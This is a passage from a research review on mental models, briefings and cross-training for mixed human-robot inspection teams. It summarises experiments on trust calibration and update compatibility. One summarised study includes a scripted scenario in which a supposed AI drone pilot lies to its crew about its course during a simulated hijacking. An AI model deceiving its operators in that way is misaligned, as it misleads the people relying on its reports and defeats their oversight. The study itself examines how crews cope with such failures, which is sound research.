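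Much of the early evidence concerns how similar team members' mental models are. Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator, and pairs with more similar models worked together and performed better. Edwards, Day and colleagues (2006) measured both similarity and accuracy in 83 pairs learning a complex video game, and found that accuracy predicted performance better. The theoretical review *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) reports that research on human teams has linked the quality of shared models to better performance, but that it is unclear how such models form, or how to quantify them, when some members are machines.

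These experiments measured performance, not calibrated trust, and they used fast games. Hull inspection is slow, and people have time to look things up or ask. Having similar mental models may well matter less when a team can stop and talk. *Measuring shared understanding of task-specific knowledge*, a case study of US Navy qualification teams, notes that little is known about how shared understanding develops in such teams.

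### Finding out what someone's model is

In a *concept map*, a person draws links between ideas such as "wet plate", "blurred picture" and "false coating report". If an operator draws eight links and an inspector draws six, and four of these are shared, there are ten different links in total and the maps' similarity is 4/10, or 0.4. To score accuracy, a researcher compares each map with a reference map, usually an expert's. For a robot, the expert is likely to be the engineer who built it. If that engineer has never flown the drone over a wet hull, the reference map will have the same gap as the other maps.

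To collect *relatedness ratings*, a researcher asks people how closely each pair of ideas is connected, say from 1 to 7, and then correlates two people's ratings. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten ideas take 45 ratings and twenty take 190, which is a lot for a shipyard crew. The ratings also leave out the direction of a connection. An operator who believes that wet plates make the drone more accurate would rate "wet plate" and "drone accuracy" as closely related, and so would one who knows that they make it less accurate.

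Asking people to predict the robot's next action avoids both problems, because their answers can be checked against what the robot does. Their scores depend on which situations are chosen, though. If a crawler drives on in 90 situations out of 100 and stops in 10, someone who always predicts that it will drive on scores 90% without knowing when it stops. On a test with equal numbers of both, that person would score 50%. A team of four people and three robots needs twelve such tests, one for each person with each robot. Predicting what a robot will do is also different from predicting whether it will succeed.

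A presentation from Georgia Tech (2023) reports that users' actions with a decision aid were enough to infer what type of mental model they had, and that the type predicted their performance. Inferring mental models this way would suit a mission in progress, when operators have no time for questionnaires, although different beliefs can lead to the same action.

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, went a step further and used a running score of the mismatch to correct people while they worked. Their participants taught a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle like sudoku by showing it three tokens at a time. The robot learned only from what the tokens had in common or how they differed. Three blue tokens taught it "blue", and three tokens of different colours taught it that colours must be unique. In each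 round people also typed what they meant to teach, in ten words or fewer, and a language model matched this text to the list of concepts the robot could learn. The Mental Model Mismatch score for round *d* is

$$S_d = 1 - \frac{\text{concepts both intended and learned}}{\text{concepts learned}}$$

The score is 1 if the robot learns nothing. Someone who means to teach "large" but shows three small tokens also scores 1, since the robot learns "small". Someone who means to teach unique colours and does so scores 0. The feedback was based on the average score over all rounds up to that point.

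The formula gives 0 for one of the paper's examples, but the paper gives 0.5. In that example, a person means to teach a robot unique shapes and unique colours, but the robot learns only the colours. The formula gives 0 because the one concept the robot learned was intended. Dividing by the number of concepts the person intended to teach would give 0.5. That seems more sensible, because a person who expects the robot to learn both concepts when it learns only one has misunderstood something.

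Richter and colleagues divided 150 people into three equal groups. People given feedback based on the mismatch score averaged 10.52 out of 13 for their teaching, compared with 9.54 for those told only whether the robot had learned anything and 8.88 for those given no feedback. The difference between the first two groups only just passed a one-sided significance test. The mismatch group also gave the lowest average rating when asked whether they had a correct mental model of how the robot learned, 2.06 out of 5, against 2.24 and 2.28 in the other groups. Perhaps they had learned what worked without being able to explain it, or the feedback had made them more aware of their mistakes. The experiment did not measure trust, and it paired each person with one simulated robot. Similar feedback could work for a drone operator who types what a flight is meant to cover and then sees what it covered.

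### Task-Specific Elaboration and Visualization

BugWright2 used a slower method that involves the whole team, which Schroepfer and colleagues call *Task-Specific Elaboration and Visualization*. It combines work analysis, in which psychologists study how people and machines divide up a job, with business process diagrams. The diagrams use a standard notation, BPMN, which typically gives each participant a lane, with boxes for activities and diamonds for decisions. The team works on one task at a time, such as measuring the thickness of a steel plate. Members map how each of them sees the task, including the robot's features, everyone's responsibilities and what happens when something unusual occurs. They then compare the versions and work towards a common one.

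In a hypothetical case, the inspector's diagram shows the crawler measuring a plate, the operator discarding any reading where the sensor made poor contact, and the inspector comparing the rest with the minimum thickness. The operator's diagram shows the readings going straight to the inspector, who discards the bad ones. Each thinks the other is filtering the readings, so nobody is. Both may understand the crawler perfectly, and a questionnaire about trust in it would miss the problem, but comparing the two diagrams makes it obvious.

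Now suppose that both diagrams showed the crawler discarding its own bad readings, when in fact it doesn't. The diagrams would match, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. To catch it, the team needs someone who knows the crawler's software or, better, a test that deliberately gives the sensor poor contact. Schroepfer and colleagues write that the method produces models that are both accurate and shared, but comparing stakeholders' versions directly improves only how well they agree, so accuracy needs a separate check.

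They also write that the method guarantees well-calibrated trust, again without measurements. A fair test would compare it with spending the same time on the manual. *Human-Robot Teams* (Schauffel, Gründling and colleagues, 2022), from the same project, compiles factsheets on 14 psychological topics from the literature and interviews with experts. These could help a team decide what to put in its diagrams.

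### Why an accurate model goes out of date

Robots change more often than most equipment. CORDIS's report on BugWright2 for April 2021 to September 2022 announced a strong push towards autonomy for the underwater crawler in the next period. An operator who had learned in 2022 what the crawler needed from them would have had to relearn it. A robot that keeps learning on the job is even harder to follow, because its behaviour can change without a new version to prompt a check.

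A mental model can also become wrong while the robot stays the same, for example when the team moves to a ship with a different coating, or from dry plates to wet ones. Some failures are so rare that people seldom see them. If a drone makes a particular kind of mistake once in 200 reports, a person who has checked 100 reports has a 61% chance of never having seen it. If four people have each checked 100 different reports, the chance that none of them has seen it is only 13%. Sharing knowledge about the robots therefore helps, provided that whoever saw the mistake tells the others. Operators of older robots had more frequent reminders of what could go wrong. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which ground robots in the field ran for 6 to 20 hours between failures.

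Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that a software update can make an AI system more accurate and still make the person and the system perform worse together. People learn from experience where a system is reliable, so if the new version makes mistakes in cases the old one handled well, they will accept those mistakes.

Before the update, the drone from the earlier example is right on 66 of 70 dry plates and 14 of 30 wet ones. Checking a report takes 15 minutes, and an uncaught error loses 100 minutes. The inspector has learned to accept the reports on dry plates and check those on wet ones.

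| Version | Right on 70 dry plates | Right on 30 wet plates | Overall accuracy | Cost if the inspector keeps the old habit | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 66 | 14 | 80% | 850 minutes | 850 minutes |
| Update 1 | 64 | 29 | 93% | 1,050 minutes | 700 minutes |
| Update 2 | 60 | 27 | 87% | 1,450 minutes | 1,300 minutes |

Update 1 is a large improvement, and an inspector who knew about it would accept every report and save 150 minutes. An inspector who still checks only the wet reports loses 200 minutes instead, because there are two more errors among the dry plates. Checking the wet reports will correct this inspector's mental model of them by showing that they have become reliable, but the new errors in the dry reports will stay hidden until they cause trouble.

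With Update 2, even an inspector with a perfect model does worse than before. The old drone made most of its errors on wet plates, so the inspector knew where to look. The new one makes fewer errors but spreads them out, so the inspector can no longer catch most of them by checking 30 reports. A team can therefore do better with a robot that is somewhat less accurate on average but makes predictable errors.

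Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* to the extent that it preserves what the old version got right:

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{cases both versions get right}}{\text{cases the old version got right}}$$

Update 1 can score at most 78/80, or 97.5%, since it gets two fewer dry plates right. The cost rises despite this high score, because the score counts all cases equally and the two new errors are in cases nobody checks. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed a training objective with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets developers trade some accuracy for compatibility. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) makes the same case more briefly.

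Their work concerns one person and one AI adviser. In a team, an update probably also makes members' mental models less similar, because some people will have read the release notes or flown the new version while others still go by the old one. The inspector may then dismiss the operator's correct warnings as out of date, or trust warnings that are out of date.

A drop in a system's reliability can do lasting damage to trust. Ososky and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang in which a diagnostic aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%. Participants who experienced the drop rated the aid as less reliable than those who had used an 80% aid from the start. The usual explanation is that people lose trust easily and regain it slowly. Ososky and colleagues suggest an alternative explanation, that the participants did not know what had changed or why. If they are right,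 telling people the cause of a change should bring their ratings closer to 80%, but the experiment did not test this.

### From an accurate model to calibrated trust

People who know what a robot can do can match their trust to its abilities. Ososky and colleagues argue that calibration depends more on a person's model of the robot than on how reliable the robot is. A robot that fails half the time can still be useful if people know when it will fail.

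*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) provides some of the better evidence. It tested short descriptions of how well an AI performs on particular kinds of case, with 225 people who had to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them notice the AI's failures and by leading them to rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were. Reliance therefore rose in some cases and fell in others, as it should if it is becoming better calibrated. The study measured reliance rather than trust as an attitude, and each person had only one AI to learn about. In Shaw's experiment with four drones, by contrast, information helped people's trust ratings more than their decisions.

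Understanding a system better can even lead people to use it less well. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally offered ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had read a description of how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read a description of what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. A possible explanation comes from a 1998 study, cited by Ososky and colleagues, of how people judge one another. People grew more confident in their picture of someone as their information became richer, whether or not it was accurate. A long technical talk about how a crawler's ultrasound works could likewise make an inspector more confident without teaching them when the sensor slips.

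Knowing the conditions in which a robot fails is more useful, but a person also has to recognise those conditions. Say the inspector knows exactly how the drone performs on wet and dry plates, but recognises only 20 of the 30 wet plates from the pictures and mistakes the other ten for dry ones. The work then takes about 1,230 minutes instead of 850, and nearly all of the extra time comes from accepting reports on wet plates that the inspector would otherwise have checked. A moisture reading attached to each report would help here, but a more accurate mental model of the drone would not.

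People also need an accurate idea of their own ability. Ososky and colleagues note that a robot may be poor at part of a job while the person is worse. The drone is right on only 47% of wet plates, and an inspector who knows this may decide to judge the photographs by eye. If the inspector is right on 40% of them, taking over is a mistake, even though the inspector's opinion of the drone is correct. Teams that run cross-training or draw process diagrams tend to concentrate on what the robots can do, and it would make sense to cover each person's record as well.

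### Whether a robot can hold a mental model

Some researchers want robots, as well as people, to hold part of the shared mental model. In a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019) start from the premise that to coordinate, team members need to share beliefs about the situation and be able to predict and redirect each other's actions. They designed a software layer that adds functions for these purposes to an existing autonomous system. One function works out whether a piece of information is relevant to a particular person at that moment, and another explains why the system chose a course of action. Their prototype let a person direct a simulated swarm of surveillance drones.

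The sceptical view rests on the definition of a mental model, which both Ososky and colleagues and the 2022 review describe as something humans use to understand the world around them. On this view a drone has a map and a planner, and calling them a mental model encourages people to expect the rest of what a human colleague would understand. Ososky and colleagues warn against applying concepts from human teams to robots without allowing for the differences. Common ground also requires more than matching beliefs. In the account of conversation that van Diggelen and colleagues use, it consists of beliefs that people share *and recognise that they share*. A drone and an operator may both have plate 40 down as wet, but for this to be common ground the drone would also need some record of what the operator believes. In simple cases the drone can be programmed to log that the operator has opened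 the report, but it can't tell whether the operator read it.

The dispute over whether a robot can have a mental model is partly about definitions. A robot can have one if a mental model is whatever lets a team member predict the others, but the question is much harder if a mental model requires understanding. Mismatches between robots cause practical problems under either definition. CORDIS's report lists giving all of BugWright2's robots a common frame for their positions and a common clock as a key challenge. Without them, a drone could report damage in one place and the crawler could measure the steel a metre away. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) studied a person working with two AI agents and report that incompatible models between the agents degraded their joint work. An operator with an accurate model of each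 robot could still be surprised by such a mismatch, because the fault lies in how the robots work together.

How people think of the robot matters too. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) argues that people may model a robot as a tool or as a teammate with something like a mind, and that the two models lead to different conflicts. Someone who sees the robot as a tool will tend to disagree with it over evidence, such as how much a dark patch in a photograph counts towards a finding of corrosion. Someone who sees it as a teammate may take the same disagreement as a lack of support or a breach of its role. An operator and an inspector could hold these different views of the same drone yet agree on every figure about its accuracy, and a test of their knowledge would then record them as having the same model.

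## Briefing people about the robots before a mission

A briefing is the earliest and easiest chance to give an operator and an inspector the same accurate picture of their drones. It can cover what each one does well, the rules it uses to choose between actions, the conditions in which it tends to fail, and who takes over from it and when. Experiments show that such information readily changes how people use a machine and what they say about it, but there is much less evidence that it brings their trust into line with what the machine can do.

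### What a briefing covers and how it should affect trust

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose three steps before a team sets out with robots on a job such as search and rescue. Team members first fill in a short survey of how much they trust the robots. Trainers then explain how the robots make decisions and where they may fail, which Webb and Hunt call *trust priming*. The team also agrees on a *concept of operations*, a set of rules for how much freedom each robot has in which situation. For example, a slow rover mapping an empty building might run by itself, while an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand back control. The rules also cover what triggers a change in a robot's freedom, when a robot must signal that it is uncertain, and who is responsible for what it does.

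Webb and Hunt have not tested this sequence, and they leave open whether the explanation works best hours, days or weeks ahead. A team assembled in an emergency may not have time for most of the sequence. Webb and Hunt also expect informed people to feel more confident in the robots, which is desirable only if people trusted the robots too little before. The inspector who rates both the crawler and the drone at 90% would trust the crawler more and the drone less after an accurate briefing.

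The effect of a briefing also depends on how much weight people give it. Suppose two inspectors are told that a new drone's reports are right 90% of the time. One gives this figure as much weight as 10 reports they have checked themselves, and the other gives it as much weight as 100. Both then check 20 reports. If the 90% figure is correct but the drone has a poor day and gets only 16 of the 20 right, the first inspector's estimate falls to 83% and the second's to 88%. If the drone is actually right only 60% of the time and gets 12 of the 20 right, their estimates fall to 70% and 85%. Giving a briefing more weight makes people less likely to overreact to a poor day, but slower to correct a wrong figure. People can judge how much weight to give a figure only if they know how many trials it is based on and the conditions of those trials.

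### Reading about an agent or practising with it

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of preparing people to work with an autonomous partner. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, each flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside another flown by a rule-based program, the agent. In each four-minute round, the pair earned 10 points for each target they identified as neutral or hostile, and 5 points for each hostile target's weapon they identified. They could identify a target from a safe distance but had to fly within its weapon's range to identify the weapon. The agent's aircraft withstood damage better than the person's. The person could let the agent set its own priorities, set them for it, or override it and steer it directly.

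One group read a six-page document about the agent, based on the model cards that developers use to describe machine-learning models. It covered how the agent planned its path and made decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, and technical details. A second group had a practice round with the agent. The third group learned only that the agent would help and how to command it. Everyone then played four rounds.

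| | Document | Practice round | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz on the agent's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

The average scores were almost identical, and the differences on the quiz were not statistically significant. With three questions and 20 people per group, only a large difference would have been. Still, the quiz results are a reason not to rely on a manual. One question asked whether the agent would head for a single nearby target or a distant cluster. Only 60% of the people who had read about its decision rules answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Most participants found the agent's formulas too complex to use while playing, and eight of those who had read the rules said they needed a round or two before they could apply them.

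The preparation had clearer effects on what people did. Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the unprepared group did, especially in the first two rounds. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing better-calibrated reliance, because the agent's tougher aircraft was better suited to the job. The unprepared group began to do the same in later rounds, so preparation mainly helped people make this choice sooner.

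Readers of the document tended to take this strategy too far and leave all the dangerous work to the agent. Doing so was worth about 1,300 points: 600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged. But the agent couldn't identify every weapon alone in four minutes, and the bonus for finishing early, worth up to 1,260 points, required all of them. Many players who tried for it lost more through damage than they gained, while the best players collected both bonuses. The readers' scores therefore varied less, with fewer very low or very high ones. A shipyard might well prefer that consistency, although the difference in spread was not statistically significant either.

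Readers also overrode the agent more and left it in automatic mode less. People who had practised with it used automatic mode more, and eight of them called it effective, compared with two people in the other groups combined. Six people who had not practised with the agent said they avoided this mode because they did not understand it and did not want to experiment once the rounds counted. How much control people kept had no significant effect on the score, so it isn't clear how much they should have relied on the agent, or whether the readers' caution was undertrust.

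After the last round, participants answered a trust questionnaire about the agent's competence and reliability, but Bowers and colleagues do not report how the groups compared. Their experiment therefore can't show whether the document or the practice raised trust, lowered it or made it more accurate.

Their interviews help in deciding what to put in a briefing. Twenty-three people valued knowing how the agent made decisions, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses compared with their own. In the two prepared groups, people with machine learning experience scored lower on the quiz than people without it (1.45 against 2.11), perhaps because they assumed the agent worked like other systems they knew. The roboticists on an inspection team may therefore need a briefing about a colleague's robot as much as the inspectors do. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with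 structured practice and free exploration, but they did not test the combination, and a team with three robots would have three documents to read.

### Warning a crew about its pilot

In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) did report trust. They studied 30 crews, each operating a simulated drone that photographed targets on the ground. In each crew, two participants, a navigator and a photographer, exchanged text messages with a pilot they believed to be a computer program. The pilot was an experimenter in another room, following a script. For each photograph, the navigator sent the pilot the target and the route restrictions, the pilot and photographer agreed on altitude and speed, and the photographer reported whether the picture was good.

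Every crew had half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, in one of three versions. *Control training* covered only the basics. *Calibration training* also warned crews that the pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and that they would have to persist with it. In that version's practice mission, the pilot was slow to answer, and a researcher told the crew to resend the message because the pilot might be malfunctioning. *Coordination training* encouraged people to pass on information in good time, and the pilot demonstrated this during practice by sending or requesting information after 20 seconds instead of 60.

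The crews then flew five 40-minute missions. The first went smoothly, and each of the others contained two failures. Some were equipment failures, such as the photographer's screen losing its flight data. In others, the pilot failed to understand a message and kept asking for the information, or flew at the wrong speed and altitude. In a simulated hijacking, it headed for an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. Participants rated their trust in the pilot after the first and fifth missions.

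| Compared with control training | Calibration training | Coordination training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the fifth mission | Higher | No significant difference |
| Eight-item trust scale | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No better | Better |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No better | No better |
| Speed at each target | No significant difference | Faster |
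| Information sent for each request made | No significant difference | More |

The crews who had heard about the pilot's flaws kept trusting it but handled its failures no better. The crews who handled them best had learned to send information promptly. Johnson and colleagues suggest this habit helped because overcoming the pilot's failures took fairly simple coordination. Equipment failures required people to route information through a teammate who did not normally provide it, which the coordination training had not prepared them to do.

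### Was the steadier trust better calibrated?

Steady trust was arguably well calibrated in a crew that expected the pilot to malfunction some of the time. The script made the pilot malfunction for up to 31 of the last 160 minutes, so the pilot worked properly about 80% of the time. A crew that expected this from the start would have no reason to lose trust when it happened, but a crew that expected a nearly perfect pilot would have to reconsider.

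But by the fifth mission all three groups had experienced the same scripted failures, and their ratings still differed. If they were using the scale in the same way, they can't all have been well calibrated. We can't tell which group was right, because nobody asked participants how often they expected the pilot to succeed. The trainings also produced a significant difference only after the fifth mission, although the warning was supposed to lower expectations from the start. The first ratings came after a mission without failures, which may have hidden an earlier effect. Perhaps people who knew that the pilot was still in development forgave it more. In the search game by Perkins and colleagues, an apology and a promise led people to accept a robot that kept losing points.

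The hijacking shows why forgiving the pilot can be dangerous. The calibration training encouraged crews to persist with the pilot when it failed to understand a message, which was the right response. But in the hijacking the pilot lied about its course, and the crew needed to stop believing it and alert an outside intelligence contact. The results for the pilot's failures combine both kinds, so they don't show whether the warning helped crews deal with misunderstood messages but made them worse at dealing with lies.

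Johnson and colleagues point out that only the pilot could steer, so these crews had to rely on it or give up. Even perfectly calibrated trust could have done little for them. A similar warning might do more good in a shipyard, where an inspector who doubts a drone can check the plate by hand. The trust result is also fragile, because an effect appeared on the single question but not on the longer scale, which covered the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence.

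Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, have since compared trust with accuracy in a much larger experiment, although it involved no robots. They showed 418 people in the UK an AI that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin, and gave each person one of five introductions to it. The simplest contained no examples. The fullest contained one confident and one unconfident prediction, and included a warning that blurring or rotating a picture could greatly change the AI's answer. Each person then rated 15 predictions from one of five sets with different mixes of right and wrong answers.

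Examples of confident or unconfident predictions did not affect calibration. The warning shifted people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the simplest introduction, but the effect was small and inconsistent. It didn't affect scores on the general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as their readiness to trust AI. The researchers also found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases.

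The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case trust was, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the AI matters more than information given beforehand.

Part of that 31% is probably built into the measure, which is the distance between a person's rating and a benchmark such as the accuracy of their set. If everyone rates every prediction at 70, people whose set was 70% accurate count as perfectly calibrated and people whose set was 50% accurate count as off by 20 points, even if nobody noticed how accurate their set was. In the raw trust ratings, the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%, so both had little effect.

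### Introductions that change people's judgement

An introduction can also change how people judge a machine without telling them anything true about its abilities. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, had people talk to the same chatbot after describing it as caring, manipulative or without motives. People who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy and empathetic, and thought it performed better. Webb and Hunt cite this result in support of trust priming, but it is at least as much a warning, because the introduction changed people's trust while the chatbot's abilities stayed the same. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reported that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance.

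A flattering introduction to a machine that moves can cause accidents. In an experiment published in 2018, 40 people rode in a simulated automated car on a motorway after an introduction designed to either raise or lower their trust in it. Those given the trust-raising introduction spent less time watching the road and the instruments, and took over more than a second later on average when they had to avoid an obstacle. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with nobody in the other group.

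How a briefing is worded may matter less than what it says. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, put 30 people in a driving simulator with a system that gave correct advice 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. Before each drive, they described either the system's chance of success or its chance of failure, for example "a relatively high chance" of success or "a relatively low chance" of failure. The wording had no significant effect on trust or on whether people followed the advice. Each person saw both wordings repeatedly, which may have made it obvious that the two were equivalent.

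The system's actual reliability did affect trust, which averaged 4.05, 3.40 and 3.09 out of 5 for the most, middle and least reliable versions. People followed its advice 100%, 76% and 52% of the time, almost exactly as often as it was right. They could see the junction for themselves, though, and made the right choice on 98% of drives. A plausible reading of these experiments is that an introduction matters a great deal if it persuades people not to look at the evidence, but little if they look anyway. For example, an inspector who hears that the drone is excellent may not check the wet plates.

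Saying nothing in advance also affects people's trust, because they then judge the robots by whatever happens first. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people supervised four or eight simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors. A computer suggested flight paths, alternating between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. Nobody had told the participants that the quality would vary, and only 15 said they noticed.

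In missions that opened with poor suggestions, people rejected an average of 2.68 good suggestions, against 2.05 in missions that opened with good ones. Timing may explain some of this, because the good suggestions came in the second and fourth quarters of the missions that opened badly and in the first and third quarters of the others. The order also had no effect on how many survivors people found. But if first impressions do last, people could distrust a drone that happens to start on a wet section of hull, even when it later works well on dry steel.

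### Briefings from a team leader

On most missions a supervisor gives the briefing, and older evidence from human teams suggests that this helps. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000), in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*, put 237 undergraduates into 79 three-person teams in a simple tank simulation. They varied the leaders' briefings, the training in how to work together, and how unfamiliar the battlefield was. The briefings and the training both affected members' mental models, which in turn improved communication and performance. Mental models and communication predicted performance more strongly in unfamiliar environments than in routine ones. This is encouraging for robot inspection, because each ship is different.

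An inspection may also involve several teams, such as the robots' operators, the ship's crew and surveyors from a classification society. DeChurch and Marks studied systems of interdependent teams and found that training the leaders improved coordination between the teams. Leadership improved the performance of the whole system by improving this coordination.

Neither result is evidence about trust in robots. A leader who briefs the team also passes on any misconceptions about the robots to everyone at once. The supervisor could reduce this risk by having the roboticists and the drone's operator correct the briefing before the rest of the team hears it.

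### A briefing for a mixed team of robots

The experiments suggest what a briefing about several different robots should contain, though the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Content | Example from a ship inspection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for each robot in each condition | One accuracy figure for the drone on dry plates, another for the drone on wet plates and a third for the crawler | Helped trust ratings more than decisions in Shaw's experiment. Untested with robots of different kinds |
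| Strengths and weaknesses compared with people's | The crawler can measure plates that a person would need scaffolding to reach | Bowers and colleagues found faster delegation with one person and one agent |
| A remedy for each kind of failure | Resend a command that the drone has missed, but stop using its reports if it has lost its position | Johnson and colleagues encouraged persistence and saw no improvement. Separate remedies are untested |
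| Who tells whom what, and when | The operator warns the inspector about wet plates before the drone's reports arrive | Johnson and colleagues' coordination training helped crews of two people and one supposed agent |
| Who takes over, and which robot comes first | The operator helps the drone before the crawler | Webb and Hunt propose agreeing on takeover rules. Untested |
| The basis for each figure | 100 checked reports, all with the current software | Untested |

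Takeover rules become more complicated with several robots, because two may need the same person at once. Suppose each of three robots needs help for five minutes in every hour, at random times. Two or more will need it at the same time about 2% of the time, or nearly ten minutes in an eight-hour day. If rain or a lost signal causes the problems, they will coincide more often. A rule that works for each robot separately can therefore leave an operator to choose between them without guidance.

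Separate records may also be hard to remember. An inspector who learns that the drone fails on wet plates might assume that the crawler does too, or might mix up the two robots' weaknesses under pressure. Researchers could test this by giving some teams one average figure for all the robots and others a separate record for each, then asking everyone how often they expect each robot to succeed in each condition. They could also include one robot whose record is wrong, to see how quickly people stop relying on a bad briefing.

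Showing people a failure may work better than describing it. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) proposes *capability onboarding*, in which people experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions before they use it unsupervised. It also proposes standard signals for what a robot can and can't do, comparable to traffic signals, so that people don't have to learn each new machine from scratch. Both ideas are untested, but a shipyard could try the first by flying the drone over ten wet plates whose condition the inspector already knows. A drone that is right on 47% of wet plates would get about half of them wrong, and would have only about a 4% chance of getting eight or more right and looking dependable.

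A demonstration of this kind suits common failures. The team would have to stage rare ones or explain them in words.

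## Cross-training: learning a robot's role by explanation, observation or switching places

Cross-training teaches each member of a team another member's job, so that they know what that person or machine needs and when. Psychologists call this knowledge of other positions *interpositional knowledge*. An inspector could learn the crawler's job in three ways. In *positional clarification*, a roboticist explains the job. In *positional modelling*, the inspector watches the crawler do it. In *positional rotation*, the inspector does it, for example by driving the crawler remotely.

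In BugWright2, Schroepfer and colleagues use the term cross-training for clarification, in which the roboticists explain their robots to the others. The project also had guidelines for reflecting on what each person needed to know. Schroepfer and colleagues write that this was effective with people from different backgrounds, but give no measurements. Much of the evidence for cross-training comes from rotation, but their account doesn't mention inspectors doing a robot's job or roboticists doing an inspector's.

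### What cross-training did for human teams

In *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning*, Volpe, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1996) randomly assigned 80 male undergraduates to work with or without cross-training, under a high or a low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance. The benefit did not depend on workload, although the researchers had expected it to.

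Two years later, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues tested rotation with 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task in *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (1998). Teams that had switched positions knew more about each other's jobs, but this time cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. The researchers suggest that people who know each other's jobs can coordinate without talking, which would help most when nobody has time to talk. If so, rotation may help a ship inspection mainly when the workload is high, such as when two robots need help at the same time.

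It is less clear whether explanation works as well as rotation. In *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, Sabella (2000) had 45 three-person teams fly missions in a helicopter simulator, and used clarification and modelling without rotation. The teams' mental models became more accurate and more similar. According to the summary in UC San Diego's *Cross Training*, Cooke and colleagues (2000) found that full cross-training significantly increased people's knowledge of other positions and had some advantages for performance, while a conceptual version did little. Two experiments published in 2002, with 45 and 49 teams, found that cross-training gave people more similar ideas of how their team worked together, but their results differed on how deep the training had to be. A shipyard would most want to know whether explanation works as well, because having roboticists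 explain their robots, as in BugWright2, should take less time than putting everyone through every job.

Sabella also found that the accuracy of a team's mental models predicted how well it coordinated, but the similarity between members' models did not. Neither predicted how much team members helped each other.

Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007), in *Testing Three Team Training Strategies In Intact Teams*, pooled earlier experiments and found that team training has a small to moderate effect on performance. They compared cross-training with training in coordination and adaptation, and with guided self-correction, in which a team reviews its own work. Training in coordination and adaptation seemed to contribute most. This fits the later result with drone crews, where people who had learned to send information promptly coped best with the pilot's failures.

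These experiments measured knowledge, teamwork and performance in human teams, so they don't show whether knowing a machine's job makes people trust the machine more accurately.

### Watching a robot get it wrong

Learning a role by observation has a drawback when the role belongs to a robot. An inspector who watches a crawler for an hour sees where it went, but may not see why. It could have been avoiding weld seams or saving its battery, and either aim could produce the same path that day.

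Teachers sometimes show pupils a wrong answer and ask them to correct it. Narayan (2026), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, used this method to teach people a robot's *policy*, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Participants watched demonstrations in which the robot behaved wrongly, and changed its actions to match the real policy. The findings suggest that seeing these errors, and explaining aloud what the robot would do and why, helped people remember the policy over time. People who inferred the robot's goal from its behaviour made the best predictions.

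A roboticist could use the same exercise in a shipyard by showing the inspector a simulated crawler that drives straight over a patch of loose rust and asking what the real one would do. This would test whether the inspector knows how the robot behaves, but the inspector would still need the robot's record to know how often that behaviour succeeds.

### An algorithm for switching places with a robot

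The best-known experiment on rotation with a robot is in Nikolaidis and Shah's *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (2013). A person places screws in three holes and a robot arm drills them. Some people want each screw drilled before they place the next, while others want to place all three first, and the robot has to learn which way its partner prefers.

Nikolaidis and Shah describe the robot's knowledge as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to represent a series of choices with uncertain results. It has four parts:

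- *S*, the set of possible situations, such as "one screw in the left hole, not yet drilled";
- *A*, the set of actions the robot can take, such as drilling or waiting;
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that situation *s* turns into *s′* after the robot takes action *a*;
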